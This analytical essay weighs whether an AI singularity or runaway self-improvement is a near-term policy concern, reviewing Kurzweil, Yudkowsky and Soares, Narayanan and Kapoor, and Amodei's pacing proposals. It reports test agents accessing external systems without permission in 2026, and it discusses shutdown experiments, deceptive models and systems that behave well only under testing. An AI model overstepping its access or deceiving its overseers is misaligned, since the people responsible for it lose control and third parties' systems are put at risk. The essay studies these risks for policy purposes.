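Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* predicts human-level AI by 2029, and this prediction holds up reasonably well against the charge of being an end-times belief. The argument starts from the falling price of computing, which anyone can check, although the step from computing power to intelligence is much weaker. Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor also sets a clear test that he could fail. He has had little reason to change the date, since many forecasters who once thought him absurdly optimistic have moved towards his view.

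The book's predictions about what happens afterwards are much weaker. Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with machines, escape death and eventually fill the universe with intelligence until it "wakes up". No observation in the next few decades could count against that last prediction, and few people outside his circle share it. The book therefore contains both an empirical forecast and something close to an end-times belief, and a correct forecast for 2029 would do little to support the promise of immortality.

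In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim, without giving a date, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly which goals a model ends up with, so a superintelligence would probably have goals they did not intend and take the resources that people need to live. Researchers can check parts of this now, for example by testing whether models pursue unintended goals. The results so far are mixed, as the shutdown experiments showed.

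The argument's greatest weakness is that few observations could count against it, which makes near-certainty hard to justify. Yudkowsky and Soares say that methods which control a weak AI may fail on one powerful enough to escape, and that people would get only one try. This is a sensible engineering worry, because a bridge that holds a bicycle may not hold a train. But it means that good behaviour in today's models reassures them very little, even though bad behaviour supports their case.

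People outside Yudkowsky and Soares's circle mostly share their concern but not their certainty. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was a 10% chance of a permanent disaster, which is far below what the two believe but far above the risk most people would accept from a new aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares also differ from the premillennialists in the remedy they propose. They want governments to agree to stop building superintelligence, and they would have no reason to ask for this if they thought the end was coming whatever people did.

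## Should it be treated as a near-term concern?

People who call the singularity a near-term concern may mean that it is likely within ten years, that it is plausible enough to prepare for, or that it should take priority over AI's other problems, such as fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs. Most of the practical debate is about one version of the singularity, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes too fast for people to understand or control the results. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence would be a disaster, but people can want governments to prepare now without sharing that certainty.

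In early 2025 astronomers estimated that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. No government put its other work aside, but astronomers gave the asteroid extra telescope time, and within weeks their measurements had practically ruled out a collision. The effort was sensible even though an impact was improbable and many other problems mattered more.

Priority depends on how much harm the next million dollars, or the next month of a legislator's time, would prevent, so likelihood doesn't determine it either. Someone who thinks the singularity is likely by 2036 could still put fraud first if she believes nothing anyone does will change how the singularity goes. If a small programme would remove most of the danger, someone who gives the singularity a 5% chance could put it first.

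The surveys make it hard to put the ten-year probability near zero. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the even-odds date for machines that outdo people at every task was 2042, only six years after the ten-year window closes. Anyone who accepts that date should give some chance to fully automated AI research before 2036, though the date is not a forecast of a singularity.

### The case for starting early

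International agreements are slow. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. By then, ChatGPT had changed much of what the law was supposed to regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

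Suppose that negotiators need five years to agree on a way of slowing AI development, and that the first clear sign of a runaway comes one year before people lose control. They would have to start four years before that sign. If the takeoff lasted only weeks, they would need to have almost everything in place before it began. This argument holds even if a runaway is unlikely, as long as preparation takes longer than the warning allows.

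Governments can act much faster against a single company. According to Fortune (2026), American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and officials' concerns led OpenAI to delay the full release of another. But stopping a release is fairly easy, because customers would notice if the company disobeyed. A runaway could happen inside a company before it released anything, and to slow it, a government would need a way to see what companies at home and abroad were training.

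Preparation can also start too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and act over long periods, so he thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly. If he is right, some safety research had to wait for better models. Treaty negotiations and work on inspection methods depend less on the details of any model, so they could have started in 2023.

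During 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies accessed external systems without permission. Amodei treats the most serious of these incidents as an early loss of control, and worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Others blame negligence. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the technology writer Alberto Romero says the safety problem is real whichever explanation is correct.

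The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the companies were merely careless, better security might be enough, and an incident of this kind is little evidence about whether future models will be controllable. If the agents' behaviour came from how developers train them, better security would only postpone the problem. For the next year or so, though, much the same measures are needed either way: tighter containment, outside checks and prompt reports when something goes wrong.

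### What the developers asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. At one count it had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

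The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this one of the letter's main strengths, because people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to slow down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, some signatories doubt that pacing will work but would rather have a plan than panic. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* reports that Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, argued that nobody can reliably build the necessary capabilities during a crisis.

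The letter has broad support, but Fortune calls its language careful and slightly vague, and the signatories never say which tools they want. The tools could range from a shared way of measuring automation to inspectors in every large data centre, and a person who welcomes the first may strongly oppose the second.

The signatories mainly argue that any company or country would lose too much by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by slowing down.

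An agreement can solve this problem only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. The real situation has more than two players. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to stop cooperating. The payoffs could also be different if a company's leaders believed that racing would probably kill them too. Slowing down alone might then be the better choice, even for a selfish company.

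OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter's aim, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

In his September essay, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and the summer's incidents had shown what could go wrong. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI followed.

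The governments that would have to approve the rest were less supportive. Romero reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

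Mowshowitz finds these proposals too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that companies could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously, and that the evaluators have not received the full access Amodei promised. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The answer matters because someone who objects only to a one-sided pause should want negotiators to start work on a general one, while someone who thinks AI's benefits are too valuable to delay should not.

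### A calculation and its weak points

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a runaway within ten years, and that a programme of preparation would reduce the resulting loss by a tenth. The expected saving is then 0.5% of the loss (0.05 × 0.1), so the programme pays for itself if the loss is more than 200 times its cost. At $10 billion a year for ten years, it would be worthwhile if the loss exceeded $20 trillion, about eight months of American economic output. An irreversible loss of control could easily cost more than that.

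These probabilities are invented, though, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the chance of a runaway is 0.1% and preparation removes 1% of the loss, preparation is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 100,000 times the cost of preparing. If the chance is 20% and preparation removes 25% of the loss, the loss only has to be more than 20 times that cost.

Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends mostly on whichever adviser gives the bigger numbers. A minister who gives these two estimates equal weight gets an expected saving of about 2.5% of the loss and a threshold of 40. The more optimistic adviser's estimate adds almost nothing to that saving. With the alarmed adviser alone, the threshold would have been 20, and a higher guess from that adviser would have lowered it further.

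Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of millions of similar drivers, and poker players can calculate their odds because they know the deck. No such record or model exists for superintelligence, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

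Preparation might also make things worse. Suppose a licensing law has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the loss and a 40% chance of adding a tenth, for example by leaving one badly run company in control. On average, the law would remove only 2% of the loss, and the threshold would rise from 200 to 1,000. If the law were as likely to do harm as good, it would never be worth passing.

Money and attention also have other uses. If hospitals could save $3 for every dollar they spent on computer security, the AI programme would have to save more than $3 per dollar to be funded first, which raises the threshold from 200 to 600. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put the singularity ahead of everything else. It matters less for a small programme, which a government can fund alongside hospital security.

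The calculation is least useful when the loss is human extinction, because nearly any proposal that might help would pass, including proposals that contradict each other. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American agencies use when they write safety rules, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. The $100 billion programme would pay for itself even if the chance of a runaway were only 1 in 80,000.

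Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 200 as a real threshold. But a government that refuses to estimate the danger still has to decide whether to spend money preparing for it, and spending nothing makes sense only if the danger is tiny or preparation is useless. The calculation still supports the more modest conclusion that a cheap measure that is unlikely to backfire can be worthwhile even if a runaway is improbable. Measures that cost more or could do more harm need stronger evidence.

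### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also give the most developed argument against expecting a singularity at all. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will spread over decades, as electricity's did. In their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that "normal" does not mean adapting to AI will be trivial or its effects predictable.

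"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and their adoption, and each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings, production lines and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Self-driving cars improve through a loop similar to the self-play of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, because better driving produces better data. This took more than two decades instead of a few hours because the cars had to learn safely on real roads.

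Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even an unlimited acceleration in AI methods would not transform society suddenly. Drug trials and building permits would still take time, and so would changing office habits. This is a strong argument against the popular picture in which everything changes within days.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for the event that worries AI developers, a runaway, because it would start in AI companies. Adoption is slow in most industries, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. They also say that the risks of AI come mainly from its use rather than its development. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against this, because the agents reached other organisations' systems during tests, before their release as products.

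Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this point in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. They therefore apply their slow-adoption argument to jobs and growth, and for safety they rely mainly on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

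Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the early internet. Computer worms spread around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers took down some of the largest shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying people to report faults, improving their browsers and operating systems, and repairing weaknesses faster. Governments did not restrict computers. Automatic tools had long been far better than people at finding some kinds of fault, and they helped defenders because anyone could use them. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar investment in defending schools, hospitals and power grids, which are often poorly protected. They also recommend guarding against biological attacks with better checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

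Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a criminal or by an AI. It is less clear that resilience would help against a system much more capable than its defenders, because society might not survive the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system is unlikely, because people using AI will be about as capable as AI alone, and because companies test a system on small tasks before they trust it with important ones. For example, a company would not give more important work to a robot that stole paperclips because somebody told it to fetch them quickly.

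That is a good answer to the danger of clumsy, literal-minded machines, but a system that behaved well only during testing would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out researchers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for it. They may be right, but they offer no evidence that detection will improve faster than deception. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk because the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. The asteroid was a speculative risk in the same sense, and astronomers responded by making more observations.

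The AI Futures Project thinks the disagreement comes down to one prediction. Its members write in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, after which estimates of what AI can't do would no longer matter. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreeing that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI". They disagree about how soon, if ever, that will happen.

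### Does the singularity distract people from present harms?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection in his 2015 essay "The Singularity—an Urban Legend?". He accepted that the singularity was possible in principle but thought that alarm about it distracted people from a closer danger, one that did not require superintelligence. In his view, people were already handing over decisions to machines that did not understand what they were doing. In 2023 he wrote in The Atlantic that AI systems that pass for people could destroy human freedom, and he wanted severe penalties for those who make them.

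Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case that fits his worry. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests, partly because one of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

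Timnit Gebru and three colleagues made a similar complaint in 2023 about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They argued that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harm that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

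With samples this large, even a modest drop in concern would probably have shown up. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about discrimination. Hoes told the University of Zurich that people who discuss distant dangers do not necessarily pay less attention to present ones.

The experiments don't show whether institutions get distracted. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for AI hearings has to divide those days between topics, and a foundation has to divide a fixed budget. The experiments also measured people's reactions to a few headlines, and reading such headlines for years may have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested the public's concern, but Dennett's objection is at least as much about what engineers, officials and managers do.

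Warnings about extinction may not attract enough attention to distract people from AI's other risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found more concern about closer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. Activists who want outside audits of AI companies might therefore do better to talk about these harms, and the same audits could also detect a runaway AI.

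### Who gains from the alarm?

Some critics suspect that talk of a singularity is advertising. A company that warns its AI could outthink humanity is also telling investors how powerful its product is. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026, which imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", read partly as "a positioning statement". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of hype and of seeking rules that suit his company.

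These are separate accusations. The charge of hype applies best to vague, dramatic predictions, which a company can make without giving anything up. It applies less well to a request for outside inspectors and legal limits, because companies rarely advertise a product by asking the government to restrict it. The employees' letter is also harder to explain as marketing than a chief executive's essay, though many signatories probably own shares in their employers.

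The charge of self-interest is more serious, because a slowdown could protect the companies already ahead. Romero thinks others will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Large companies can also afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. But the effect depends on the rule. A limit that applies only to the most capable models would hold back the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up, while a licence that every developer had to buy would favour the leaders. Legislators should therefore check which companies each proposal would hold back.

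As with the comparison to religion, the charge that Anthropic's claims are marketing doesn't show that they are false. It is a good reason to ignore the company's promotional language and ask for its data. METR's study partly met that need, though Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

Concentrating power is dangerous whatever anyone's motives. Narayanan and Kapoor call limiting how many people have powerful AI "nonproliferation", after the policy on nuclear weapons. If only a few companies may build advanced models, a fault in one model affects everyone who relies on it, as worms once spread through computers that all ran Windows. Only those companies' own researchers would have full access for safety research. The state would also gain lasting power over what people may build and publish.

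Enforcement would probably require more and more of that power. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that although nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make, nonproliferation still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The methods for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think freely available models are only months behind the best private ones. The American government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and government decisions later ended most restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

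Their figure of a few months weakens the case for nonproliferation more than the case for pacing. Nonproliferation is meant to widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else, whereas pacing would slow the leaders. Followers would slow down too if they rely heavily on copying the leaders' methods. Otherwise they would catch up and then overtake the leaders, which is why Amodei wants chip export controls and an international agreement.

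Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure "extraordinary" if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, places the burden on someone other than the person who causes the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

A speed limit on AI self-improvement would restrict companies before they had done any harm, but it would raise fewer concerns than an emergency order banning open models because terrorists might use them. A legislature could pass the limit in the ordinary way, and a company that lost control of its own system would be the cause of the harm, unlike a toolmaker whose customer commits a crime. The limit could raise more concerns if officials interpreted "self-improvement" broadly, since software companies use AI to improve their software.

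### Measures that don't depend on a date

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many policies that would help however AI develops. These include whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting, early-warning systems, and more technical expertise in government. In their joint essay with the AI Futures Project, they also support openness and outside audits. Both groups agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one, even though Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it to happen. As Jotwell points out, they oppose safety laws that they consider too aggressive, and their argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms.

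The AI Futures Project would go much further. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with American rules that delay any AI above a chosen level of capability. An open letter calling for a more drastic measure, a moratorium on superintelligence, had more than 50,000 signatures by late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

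| Measure | Value if AI stays a normal technology | Value if a runaway is near | Who could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Companies and regulators learn from failures | Outsiders hear about trouble sooner | Both sides |
| Audits, including of how much AI research AI does | Buyers and regulators get reliable information | A runaway is harder to hide | Both sides |
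| Better defences for hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers | Less crime and fewer accidents | Some protection, perhaps not enough | Both sides |
| Research on how to verify a slowdown | Little, though it may help with other agreements | Countries could act without years of delay | Both sides, if it creates no new powers yet |
| A speed limit on AI-led research | Useful research arrives later | More time to test each system | Mostly people who expect a runaway soon |
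| An international ban on runaway self-improvement | High cost and intrusive inspections | Possibly the only measure strong enough | Mostly people who expect a runaway soon |
| Wide release of powerful open models | More competition and better defence | Dangerous systems are harder to recall | Mostly people who think a runaway unlikely |

The last row shows that caution can support opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models, with care, because they spread power and help defenders. They concede that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control and that governments should be ready to change course.

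*Pacing the Frontier* calls for work that is more contentious than the measures both sides accept, but less so than those only one side accepts. Learning how to check another country's data centres costs far less than closing them, and a government that never needs the method will have lost little. Critics may fear that officials will find a use for the method once they have it. A legislature could reduce that danger by funding the research now and requiring a separate vote before anyone used the results to restrict development.

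Someone who thinks a runaway is thirty years away could also support that research, since treaties may take almost as long. That person would have much less reason to accept a speed limit today, because it would delay medicines and other benefits for decades before the danger arrived. More than half of the AI researchers in the small Cybernews survey favoured slowing or pausing the most advanced systems, but a government can start on the audits, defences and verification methods without agreeing with them.
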